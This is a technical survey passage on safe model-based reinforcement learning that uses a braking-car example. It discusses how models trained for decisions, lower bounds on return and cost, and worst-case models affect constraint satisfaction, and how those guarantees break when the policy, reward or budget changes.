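Suppose a planner starts full braking 30 metres from a wall unless its model predicts that the car needs more distance to stop. At 20 metres per second, a model with braking constant $b$ predicts a stopping distance of $200/b$ metres, so the planner brakes at 30 metres or $200/b$, whichever is larger. With $b=8$ the predicted distance is 25 metres, and the planner brakes at 30. On ice the car needs 50 metres and hits the wall at 12.6 metres per second. Yet the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, because a slightly lower $b$ would not change the plan. Gradient training therefore leaves $b$ at 8 however often the car crashes. A derivative-free search could escape by trying a value below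 6.67, which would make the planner brake earlier.

At exactly 6.67, the slope is zero on one side and −4.5 metres per unit of $b$ on the other. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, say that interior-point solvers easily avoid this problem because they approach a limit gradually, which smooths the switch. But smoothing helps only near the switch, so a constraint that the model wrongly predicts to be far away still provides almost no training signal.

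Limits on the controls can also block the gradient. In Amos and colleagues' method, any control at its bound has a derivative of zero. Once the car's brakes are fully on, a small model change no longer affects the braking command, so training can correct the model only through earlier decisions. The method handles control limits exactly but represents state limits as penalties or barriers.

The planning problem may also have no solution. At 24 metres and 20 metres per second, a model with $b=8$ predicts that every plan hits the wall. A planner with a hard limit then returns no action, and there is nothing to differentiate. Engineers usually add a slack variable $\sigma \ge 0$, replace the limit with $g \le \sigma$ and penalise each unit of slack by $w$. The planner then brakes fully and predicts an overrun of 1 metre. If $w$ is high enough, the planner uses slack only when no safe plan exists.

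Gros and Zanon also need this relaxation for learning, because no update can use an infinite penalty. During training, violating the limit therefore carries only a finite penalty, so a controller can improve its score by accepting some violations in return for more reward.

Even when the planner's derivative works, training also needs the other factor in the chain rule, which is the effect of an action on the real result. That effect comes from real runs or from a value function learned from them. If none of the runs broke the limit, the data may not show how much harm a violation does.

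### A wrong model with the right decisions

A designer can also leave the model wrong and change the planner's objective. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ now be the lowest expected total penalty on the real system after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ its minimum over actions. With $\hat s'$ for the model's next state, Gros and Zanon replace the penalty at each step with

$$\hat\ell(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(\hat s')\big]$$

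and add $V^*$ at the last predicted state. When the planner sums these over $N$ steps, most of the terms cancel and leave

$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big[Q^*(\hat s_k,a_k)-V^*(\hat s_k)\big].$$

Each bracket is zero for the best action and positive for a worse one, so the planner chooses the best real action first, even if its predictions of the next states are wrong.

In the example with output $u^2$, changing $\theta$ alone could not raise the input above 0.707. But with $\theta = 0.866$ and the penalty on input lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the planner chooses an input of 0.866, the true optimum.

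A hard constraint counts as an infinite penalty, so the adjustment also moves the planner's constraints. Suppose the model predicts full braking of 8.8 metres per second squared, but the true value is 8. The planner then needs an extra margin of 2.3 metres at 20 metres per second, but only 0.6 metres at 10 metres per second. A fixed margin would be unsafe at high speed or wasteful at low speed, so the adjusted constraint has to depend on the state.

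The theorem requires $V^*$ to stay finite along the model's predictions under the optimal policy. If the designer drops the terminal term and uses an unlimited horizon, the discounted $V^*$ must also shrink to zero along those predictions. Gros and Zanon give an example where it does not. The optimal feedback gain is 0.5, but the wrong model predicts that this gain makes the state grow by half at every step. The planner therefore chooses a gain of 4/3, and the resulting penalty on the real system works out to about 2.6 times the optimal one.

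Computing $\hat\ell$ also requires $Q^*$, which already determines the optimal policy. In practice, Gros and Zanon choose formulas with adjustable parameters for the penalty, constraints and model, then tune the parameters by reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that in most non-trivial cases no parameter values make these formulas exactly right, so the guarantee does not apply to the tuned controller.

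In their first simulation, the target lay on the lower bound of one state, and random disturbances pushed that state below it. The controller often violated the bound at first, then learned to avoid these heavily penalized violations by changing its penalty and adding a bias to its predictions. The model did not converge to the true dynamics. When they kept the model fixed, training mostly tightened the bounds, and performance was worse. In a second simulation, of an industrial evaporator, tuning lowered the penalty by about 7% and kept the product concentration further above its quality limit.

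An engineer can avoid testing every update on the real system by keeping the old controller running, training a new one on the data the old one generates, and verifying the new one before installing it. For critical limits, Gros and Zanon suggest robust planners that account for several possible dynamics at once.

Some systems now keep the dynamics model fixed. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses a vehicle model that is often accurate enough and trains a network to set the planner's targets and penalties. Running the planner in large batches on GPUs makes this practical, though it still takes more compute than a simple neural policy.

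### Conditions for optimal decisions

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, ask which models lead to optimal decisions without any change to the objective. With $V^*$ again measuring return, a sufficient condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[V^*(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[V^*(s')] = \Delta \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where $\Delta$ is a constant. If it is zero, the model is value equivalent for the optimal value function. Any other constant shifts the value of every action equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Their necessary and sufficient condition is weaker and amounts to requiring the same best actions in every state.

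A battery that earns money by selling electricity illustrates the problem. Its charge must stay between 0 and 1, and random imbalances change it by up to 0.05 per step. A model that predicts the average next charge has no error on average, but a controller planning with it can sell until the battery is empty. The next imbalance would then take the charge below zero about half the time. The best policy operates close to this limit, and the policy planned with the average model differed significantly from the best one.

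A deterministic model can still be optimal here by predicting a less favourable charge near the limit, which in effect builds a safety margin into the forecast. But such models can look strange. In a second version of the battery problem, where the battery's average behaviour is linear, $\Delta = 0.15$ gave a model that was undefined in places, $\Delta = 0.1$ gave one with jumps, and $\Delta = 0.11$ gave one that was continuous but nonlinear.

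Average predictions are often good enough when a controller only has to hold a smooth system near a target. Anand and colleagues expect larger gains from training the model through the controller when the goal is to save money or energy, because the best policy often doesn't settle at one operating point. In a simulated house with heat pumps, they tuned a fitted model by reinforcement learning, which improved a combined score for comfort and electricity cost by about 9%. The fitted model was already right on average and lacked only the random noise. They say they did not specifically address constraint satisfaction or safety.

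### Checking a model that is no longer a forecast

Training through the controller improved on competent controllers by 7% to 12% on the quadrotor, evaporator and house. However, the engineer can no longer test a model in the most direct way, by comparing its predictions with recordings. The model with parameters 1.69 and 2.45 controls its system perfectly but would fail that test, as would a dangerous model, so the test can't distinguish them. The predicted constraint cost isn't a reliable test either, because training may have distorted the dynamics to compensate for a poor penalty or a short horizon.

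Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the lowest prediction loss among those that meet the condition for optimal decisions. This would avoid distorting the model unnecessarily, but they find the problem hard to solve in practice. Adding a prediction term to the task loss is easier, though Bansal, Chen and colleagues point out that someone has to tune its weight.

An engineer can also keep two models, one trained through the planner to choose actions and one trained by likelihood to check them. For the single-state system, the second model would predict a next state of 0.38, which is over the limit of 0.2, so the engineer would reject the plan. The second model may still be wrong about rare hazards, but the engineer can measure its errors against recordings and set a margin to allow for them.

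## Joint objectives that bound real return and real cost

Training a model through its controller requires scoring it on real runs, because the return a planner predicts can be far above the return it achieves. Another approach is to train the model and policy together to maximize a lower bound on real return that can be estimated from model rollouts. Neither can then gain by exploiting a prediction error, and the real return is at least the final value of the bound.

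### A lower bound on real return

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derived such a bound. Let $R(\tau) > 0$ be the return of a trajectory $\tau$. The current policy produces that trajectory with probability $p(\tau)$ in the real environment and $q(\tau)$ in the model. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns an average over real trajectories into an average over imagined ones:

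$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] = \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log R(\tau) + \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big].$$

The last step applies Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The policy's action probabilities appear in both $p$ and $q$ and cancel, leaving a sum of $\log p(s'\mid s,a) - \log q(s'\mid s,a)$ over the steps. This sum lowers the score when the model produces transitions that are rare in reality. The bound holds no matter how inaccurate the model is.

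The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the distribution

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\mathbb{E}_p[R]},$$

so the model that makes the bound exact is not the true one. In the earlier example of late braking, the car either stopped far from the wall or touched it, with equal probability, and touching it earned more reward. Adding 1 to each return makes them positive, at 1 and 3, with an average of 2. The true model gives a bound of 1.73. A model that puts the chance of touching the wall at 0.75 gives exactly 2. The log ratio corrects for this distortion in the return, but an engineer who read the crash probability directly from the model would get 0.75 instead of 0.5. If crashing lowered the return, the model would understate the risk instead.

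For discounted returns, the bound becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem inside the model, with the modified reward

$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma).$$

This version is generally not exact for any model. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a version that can be exact, but it may require a model that remembers past states, and they have no algorithm for it.

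### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Because $p$ is unknown, the program trains a classifier $C(s,a,s')$ to tell real transitions from imagined ones that start from the same state and action. When trained on equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier outputs $p/(p+q)$, so $C/(1-C)$ equals $p/q$. For example, if a next state occurs 10% of the time in reality and 40% of the time in the model, the classifier outputs 0.2 and the ratio is one quarter.

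Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the model.
2. Add the classifier's log ratio to the log reward, and improve the policy on the total.
3. Adjust the model to raise $V(s') + \log\frac{C}{1-C}$, so that it produces next states that are valuable and look real.
4. Retrain the classifier, and occasionally collect new real data.

In a small grid with random slips, this procedure learned faster than Q-learning with a perfect model, probably because the slips in the learned model tended to push the agent toward the goal. In a second grid, the model was misspecified. It had to make the same prediction for every cell in a three-by-three block, which blurred the obstacles. The classifier gave low scores to transitions near the obstacles, and the agent went around them. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to go through a wall and never reached the goal.

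On simulated robots, including the classifier term hurt performance. The term discourages the agent from visiting states where the model is wrong, which are often the states it needs to explore. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore kept the new model update but trained the policy on ordinary reward, so the bound no longer applies. This version performed about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks. On four manipulation tasks, it beat MBPO on all four ($p \le 0.03$) and a model-free method on two. These gains support the new model update but do not test the bound.

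The learned models were also visibly optimistic. On one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. On another, the half-cheetah was more likely to stay upright after tripping than under the true dynamics. If falling were the constraint cost, a planner that used the model's predictions directly would underestimate that cost.

### The same bound with a latent model

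Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-based RL*, extended the bound to compressed states. An encoder $e$ turns each observation into a latent state $z$, a model $m$ predicts the next one, and the policy acts on $z$. The log ratio at each step becomes

$$\log e(z'\mid s') - \log m(z'\mid z,a),$$

and all three components train on the same objective without generating images. The encoder can now raise the score by making its own states easier to predict, so it may drop a rare hazard as readily as a billboard.

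After 200,000 steps, the method had the highest return on four of five locomotion tasks, averaged over five runs. On a simulated humanoid it scored 5,306, compared with about 500 for SAC-SVG, the most similar method with separate objectives. The two methods also use different networks, so the ablations are better evidence of the objective's effect. In these tests, performance depended heavily on the term that keeps predicted and encoded states consistent. The value term brings future return into the representation, but removing it from the encoder's training had little effect.

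The practical version multiplies the log ratio by 0.1 and uses the reward instead of its logarithm. Ghugare and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Turning the bound into a limit on cost

Neither paper includes a constraint, but the algebra applies to any positive quantity, so replacing return with cost gives a lower bound on real cost. This bound can prove that a policy exceeds its cost budget but not that it stays within it.

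A designer who needs an upper bound can subtract the cost from a constant. Let $B$ be at least as large as the total cost $C(\tau)$ of any run. Then $B - C(\tau)$ behaves like a return, and the same steps give

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; B - \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log(B - C(\tau)) + \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big]\Big).$$

If the right-hand side is at most $d$, the policy meets its budget. The table shows how tight the bound is for a car whose true crash rate is one in 1,000 runs. It compares a perfect model with one that has the right crash probability but makes small errors elsewhere, with a total divergence of 0.001 per run.

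| Constant $B$ | Bound with the perfect model | Bound with small errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.0047 | 0.0057 |
| 2 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0110 |

A low constant penalizes each imagined crash heavily, and a high one multiplies every other model error. Over 50 steps, the errors in the last column amount to a divergence of only 0.00002 per step, which for a Gaussian prediction of one variable means a mean off by 0.6% of the standard deviation. Since every entry in the table is above 0.001, a policy that used the whole budget could not be certified with either model, so the car would have to brake earlier than necessary.

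Training the model on the bound can make the bound tighter. With $B = 1$, the bound is exact when the model reproduces the real distribution of safe runs and never predicts a crash. The crash rate then appears only in the log ratio, because safe runs are slightly more common in the model than in reality. For a crash rate of 0.001, the log ratio sums to about −0.001 over each run.

Even a very good classifier is therefore not accurate enough to enforce a strict crash limit. Suppose the crash budget is 0.1%, the real crash rate is 1%, and the classifier overestimates the log ratio by 0.0002 at each of 50 steps. The calculated bound on the crash rate is then 0.005%, so the policy appears to be well within its budget when it is actually at ten times the budget. Near an output of 0.5, that error means the classifier outputs 0.50005 instead of 0.5. Eysenbach and colleagues state that their objective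 can stop being a lower bound when the classifier is not the best possible one.

Reward and cost also need different models if both bounds are to be exact. In the late-braking example, the return bound is exact when the model's chance of touching the wall is 0.75, and the cost bound with $B=1$ is exact when that chance is zero. A designer can train two models or accept that at least one bound will be loose.

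Another upper bound uses exponentiated cost. For any $\eta > 0$,

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\eta C(\tau)}\big] = \frac{1}{\eta}\max_q\, \mathbb{E}_q\big[\eta\, C(\tau) + \log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau)\big].$$

With $\eta = 1$ and a crash rate of 0.001, this gives 0.0017. An earlier method, VMBPO, maximizes the corresponding quantity for return. Eysenbach and colleagues show that this makes VMBPO seek risk, because the quantity increases with variance. Cost is minimized, so the same property makes a policy cautious. But the right-hand side is a maximum over models, so any model other than the worst one may give a value that is too low.

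### Adding uncertainty to predicted cost

*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the density ratio. It leaves the model as a likelihood fit and inflates the predicted cost wherever the model may be wrong. Let $u(s,a)$ be at least the total variation distance between the real and predicted next-state probabilities, and let $\beta$ be the largest possible cost value. A policy is within budget in reality if

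$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le d,$$

where $\hat p$ is the learned model. Because the average runs over imagined states, the program can calculate it before the policy ever runs. Shmueli and Shperberg's safety margin, by contrast, depends on errors in the states that the policy really visits.

For a problem with finitely many states and actions, the paper derives a suitable $u$ from the number of times $n(s,a)$ the agent has tried each action in each state. With probability $1-\delta$, every policy in $K$ rounds of training is safe if

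$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}.$$

The paper's test grid has 64 states and four actions, and training uses 30 rounds of 500 samples. Even if the final data covered every action equally, the formula would give a $u$ of about 1.35 at 95% confidence. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the theorem adds no information in this case. The paper acknowledges that its penalty can be so large that no policy qualifies.

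The practical version uses $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ instead and adjusts the scale $\kappa$ after each round according to real cost:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

This resembles a Lagrange multiplier update, but $\kappa$ multiplies uncertainty instead of predicted cost. Raising $\kappa$ can therefore help even when the cost predictor misses a hazard completely. This works only if the model is more uncertain about the dangerous action than about the safe one, so it fails when the model's predictions are wrong but their estimated uncertainty is low.

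Over 100 random grids, the adaptive version recorded no violations, while without a penalty an average of 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the limit. Final returns were nearly the same, at 0.494 and 0.50. But the theorem does not cover the adaptive scale, and the paper's appendix suggests that the first policy may have broken the limit, which is hard to reconcile with zero recorded violations.

The larger tests used a half-cheetah with a speed limit (100 training episodes) and a racing game in which any skid counted as a violation (200 training episodes). Each cell gives the return, the cost and the number of episodes over the limit.

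| Penalty scale $\kappa$ | Half-cheetah (cost limit 152) | Racing game (cost limit 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456, 144, 1.7 | 21.7, 0.4, 93 |
| 10 | −37, 5, 0 | 1.0, 0.4, 52 |
| 1 | 1,093, 112, 0 | 6.2, 0.4, 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774, 180, 70 | 35.4, 2.3, 149 |
| 0 | 1,588, 198, 80 | 26.9, 9.3, 184 |

The adaptive scale gave the best return among the settings that kept the half-cheetah within its limit. A fixed scale of 1 caused fewer violations on both tasks but gave lower returns, and an engineer would not know in advance that 1 was a good choice. In these tests $u$ was a heuristic that the formal guarantee does not cover. It was based on the largest predicted noise in an ensemble for the half-cheetah and on disagreement between networks for the racing game.

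### Training the model against the policy

Instead of measuring uncertainty, a program can search for the worst model that still fits the data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, do this for agents that learn only from recordings. They look for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\hat p \in \mathcal{M}} J_{\hat p}(\pi),$$

where $J_{\hat p}$ is the return in model $\hat p$. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains models whose squared total variation distance from the likelihood fit, averaged over the recordings, is at most $\xi$. If the true dynamics are in the set, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the real one.

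Averaging over the data barely constrains the model where data are scarce. With $\xi = 0.01$, the model's predictions can change completely on 1% of the recorded transitions, which is the share of the car's recordings made on ice. A worst-case model could therefore predict that the brakes fail on ice.

Nobody knows how to find the worst model exactly, so Rigter and colleagues alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the model by gradient descent. The adjustment makes next states less likely if their value is higher than expected. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), which builds on this work, describes the resulting loss as an adversarial term plus an ordinary likelihood term. If gradient descent doesn't reach the worst model, the predicted return can again be too high.

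A model that is pessimistic about reward can be optimistic about cost. In the late-braking example, the worst outcome for reward is stopping far from the wall, which has no constraint cost. A model trained to lower the return would always predict that outcome and assign zero probability to a crash. To keep the cost within budget, the program would have to train a separate model to raise the predicted cost.

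Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policy with a reference policy that the designer already has. Their method, ARMOR, solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha}\; J_M(\pi) - J_M(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ contains every model whose fitting loss is within $\alpha$ of the best. Copying the reference gives a difference of zero in every model, so the solution has a worst-case difference of at least zero. If the true model is in the set, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the reference in reality, even if the recordings never show what the reference does.

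The same argument works for constraint cost, though Bhardwaj and colleagues do not consider it. A designer could accept only policies whose cost is no higher than the reference policy's in every plausible model. Unlike a fixed budget, this condition can always be met, because the reference policy meets it. It guarantees only that the car is protected as well as it would be under the reference driver, and only if the set of plausible models includes the true dynamics. Their practical algorithm also replaces the strict set of models with a penalty on fitting error, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

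### Different worst cases for reward and cost

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate worst-case model for the constraint. The constraint keeps a utility above a threshold, which is equivalent to limiting cost if the utility is a constant minus the cost. Each update first improves the reward under the dynamics worst for reward, then changes the policy as little as possible to restore the constraint under the dynamics worst for utility.

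Their theorem limits how far an update can break the constraint, but does not rule out a violation. The limit gets smaller as $\delta$, the largest change allowed in the policy, gets smaller, and it contains a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two actions, total utility can't exceed 100, and guaranteeing a violation of at most 1 would require a $\delta$ of about $10^{-13}$ or less. A learner would make almost no progress with such small updates.

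The method did better in experiments than this bound suggests. On a gambling problem and a frozen lake, it satisfied the worst-case constraint, while a method that ignored model uncertainty did not. On a third problem, both methods satisfied it. However, the designer has to supply the set of possible dynamics, and the worst case covers only that set, so it doesn't account for wet roads if the set contains only dry ones.

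Xue and colleagues rely on a similar assumption. They prove that PROCO's estimate of danger is at least as high as the true value under any dynamics in the ensemble. The guarantee applies to the real system only if its dynamics are among those the ensemble represents.

### Recent guarantees during training

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a model and a policy together on a bound for real constraint cost. Methods still usually train the two separately. In *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a driving system, the constrained objective updates the policy and its multipliers using rollouts from a learned model, but it does not update the model. *SafeDojo* follows the same pattern.

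*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead obtains its guarantee from how the agent acts, starting from a cautious policy known to be safe. During a real run, the agent tracks the cost so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come under the cautious policy, and switches to that policy when necessary to stay within budget. For the car, this would mean handing over to a cautious driver while there is still room to stop. With high probability, every training episode then satisfies the constraint.

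The learning policy can train in the model without a cost limit. An imagined run ends wherever the cautious policy would take over, and the learning policy receives only the cautious policy's expected return, which is lower. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch. Safety no longer depends on the learning policy's training, but it still requires a cost estimate that is actually pessimistic.

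*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy its algorithm selects during training has an expected cost within budget. The experiments average cost over a finite number of test runs, so they can only estimate the expected cost.

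## What happens when the policy, task or constraint changes

Guarantees during training usually assume that the cost function and the budget stay fixed. A decision-aware model also depends on its intended use staying the same, because it is accurate only where that use required accuracy. If the use changes, errors that were harmless before can start to matter. A value-equivalent model is right for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions. Enlarging these sets makes the model more general, but fewer models then qualify as acceptable. A gradient-weighted model is right for the value estimate that supplied its weights.

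### When the policy improves

The policy changes most often, because the agent keeps updating it as it learns. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, point out that an agent faces a sequence of value-prediction problems. Each policy improvement changes both the states the agent visits and their values. A weighting computed from one value function may therefore be wrong for the next.

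Suppose the car has an ice sensor and, early in training, always brakes 60 metres from the wall. It needs 25 metres to stop on dry road and 50 on ice, so the crash probability is zero on both surfaces. A loss that weights errors by their effect on this probability therefore gives the surface no weight. The loss doesn't increase if the model wrongly predicts that an icy road will turn dry.

The policy then learns to brake at 30 metres, which earns more reward. At that distance, the car stops on dry road but crashes on ice. The planner chose to brake later using a model whose training gave it no incentive to predict ice correctly. New weights would correct the model only after the policy had changed.

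Voelcker and colleagues designed VaGraM so that training would not diverge when the value function changes. But its weights still come from the current value estimate, so a model trained with them may not suit a new policy, task or constraint.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong about other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far a value-based model can be trusted beyond the policy that collected its data. They trained 30 agents on balancing a pole, 30 on landing a simulated spacecraft and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all with deterministic dynamics. From a given state, they compared the real and predicted rewards for a sequence of $h$ actions:

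$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\Big|.$$

MuZero's value network plays no part in this sum, so the error comes from the model alone.

Even for the agent's own policy, the model was accurate only over short horizons. The error grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was the number of steps the training loss covers (10 for the pole and the spacecraft, 5 for Breakout). He et al. then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole and four for the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

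A sensible policy would never choose many of those sequences. In a more relevant test, He and colleagues used models and policies they had saved at different points in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own training step. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models made large errors on later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ. A planner that uses an early model may therefore fail to recognize a better policy.

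MuZero's search limits the harm by favouring familiar actions. At each point in the search tree, it tries the action with the highest score,

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi_\theta(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $z$ is the hidden state, $Q$ the estimated value of the action, $N$ the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ a number close to 1.25. The policy prior $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the policy network assigns to the action. Because the network learns to imitate the agent's past choices, the prior steers the search toward actions that the model predicts well.

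He and colleagues tested the model's contribution by replacing the value network in the search with random rollouts in the model. When every action had the same prior, search failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout, and on the pole it did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. With the learned prior, search outperformed the policy network on the pole and the spacecraft, but by far less than it would have with a perfect model, and in Breakout it did not improve on the policy network at all. Measurements on the pole task confirmed that the learned prior kept the search on paths where the model's errors were smaller.

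The same prior can be a problem when a designer needs the agent to behave differently. Suppose the old policy coasts with probability 0.99 and brakes with probability 0.01, and both actions have the same estimated value. By the formula above, the search tries coasting 98 times before braking scores equally well. With the 50 simulations per move that MuZero uses in Atari, the search would never try braking. A new cost could lower the estimated value of coasting and make the search try braking sooner, but only if the model predicts that cost.

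He and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models with additional losses. They suspect that predicting observations would help a model generalize when data are scarce, but did not test this.

### When the reward changes

In medicine, the effects of a drug may stay the same while the priorities of treatment change. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, trained simple models for this situation. They combined two rewards as $R_w = wR_1 + (1-w)R_2$, where the preference $w$ may change after training. With $J_w(\theta)$ for the real return under $R_w$ of the policy planned with model $\theta$, their objective is

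$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim P(w)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar w}(\theta) \ge \delta.$$

The model must achieve a return of at least $\delta$ under the training preference $\bar w$ and, within that constraint, the highest possible average return over the preferences the designer expects. The designer only has to supply the range of those preferences. This works because many models can achieve the same return on the training reward but very different returns on other rewards.

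One test contains a hazard that the training reward ignores. An agent moves along one of two axes at a time, 1.5 units per move on the first and 5 on the second, but the model class has a single step length for both. The training reward depends only on the first axis, so a model specialized for it learns a step of about 1.5. Likelihood training gives the average of the two step lengths, 3.25. The hazard appears in a second reward, which rises along the second axis up to 13, then drops to −201.

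Suppose the second reward now also counts, and the agent stands at 10 on the second axis. The specialized model predicts that another move along that axis leads to 11.5, but the agent would land at 15, beyond the cliff. The likelihood model predicts 13.25, so its planner avoids the move. In the experiment, the specialized model's return fell sharply as the preference moved away from the one used in training. The likelihood model transferred better, and the robust model did best.

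In the second test, a simulation of chemotherapy, Sharma and colleagues trained linear models with a weight of 0.75 on shrinking the tumour and 0.25 on avoiding side effects, and expected the first weight to range from 0.5 to 1. For patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, the robust model's policies reduced tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the specialized model. With more doses, both reduced it by about 50%. Even without the constraint on training return, the robust model kept about 95% of the specialized model's return under the original preference.

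But the robust model still predicts drug concentration poorly. Its root mean squared error was 1.70, compared with 3.94 for the specialized model and 0.14 for the likelihood model. It predicts that concentration rises as treatment goes on, an effect absent from the likelihood model. This bias discourages late doses, which helps when side effects matter more. If a hospital later set a hard limit on drug concentration, the robust model would be unsuitable for checking whether a treatment stays within it.

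The third test used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The training reward covered blood pressure and kidney function, and the new reward added oxygen levels and consciousness. The specialized model's estimated return dropped significantly when the reward changed. The likelihood model was less sensitive to the change but had a low return overall, and the robust model transferred best. These are estimates from past treatment decisions, so they do not show how patients would have fared under the new policies.

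Sharma and colleagues also compare bounds on the loss in value. For a specialized model under a new preference, the bound is

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward and no reward is negative. For any discount factor above one half, this exceeds the largest possible value, so it gives no guarantee at all. The robust model's bound can be useful, but only for preferences on which training has made its error small.

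### A tighter budget

A constraint can change even when the dynamics and the reward do not. The simplest change is a smaller budget, which raises the Lagrange multiplier and so changes the policy. Suppose again that the car's stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and that each extra metre of margin reduces the reward by one point. The multiplier is then the reward lost per metre of margin divided by the reduction in crash probability per metre. The last column of the table shows the effect of a model predicting a stopping distance 5 centimetres too short.

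| Crash budget | Margin needed | Multiplier | Real crash rate with the model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23 cm | 4 | 3.4 times the budget |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 cm | 30 | 4.8 times the budget |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 cm | 2,200 | 8.3 times the budget |

When the cost budget is tightened, the same model error leads to a larger violation relative to the budget. If the model was trained on the combined score, errors in reward and cost that cancelled at the old multiplier also no longer cancel at the new one.

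*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the cost budget at test time in five environments. Average cost stayed within most budgets. Violations occurred mostly when the budget was near zero, where small errors in the model or the value network can be enough to exceed the limit. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the policy the cost expected over the rest of the episode as an input, so one policy can adapt to different constrained tasks.

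*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a threshold for the immediate cost of each action. The threshold can block a single high-cost action that a limit on average cost would allow. But it would not protect the car if only contact with the wall counts as a cost, because coasting for too long has no immediate cost.

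### A moved hazard

When a hazard moves, the cost function still measures the same thing, but the model has to be accurate somewhere else. Suppose the road has a stretch of gravel, where full braking slows the car at only 6 metres per second squared. The car has always coasted across the gravel and braked later, on asphalt. A model that predicts 8 on both surfaces gives the correct reward and cost for every policy the car has used.

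Someone then puts up a barrier at the end of the gravel. The model predicts that the car can stop in 25 metres, but the car needs 33. If it starts braking 25 metres away, it hits the barrier at 10 metres per second. Giving the planner the barrier's position does not help, because the error is in the model's dynamics.

A controller using a likelihood-trained model would avoid this crash only if the training data included enough braking on gravel and the model class could distinguish the surfaces. An engineer can collect the missing data by making test stops on gravel before the barrier goes up.

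### A wholly new cost

A new cost may depend on information the model has discarded. Suppose the designer adds a cost of 1 whenever the brakes overheat, with a budget of 0.05. The brakes are already hot on one approach in ten, and on those approaches braking late overheats them. Braking early is always safe. Late braking earns a reward of 1, and early braking earns 0.9.

With the temperature available, the planner brakes early only when the brakes are hot, so it earns 0.99 on average and never overheats them. But if temperature had no effect on the old reward or cost, a compressed state may be the same for hot and cold brakes. The best cost predictor for that state assigns late braking a cost of 0.1 on every approach. To meet the budget, the planner can brake late on a random half of the approaches. Its average reward then falls to 0.95, and the brakes overheat in 5% of runs.

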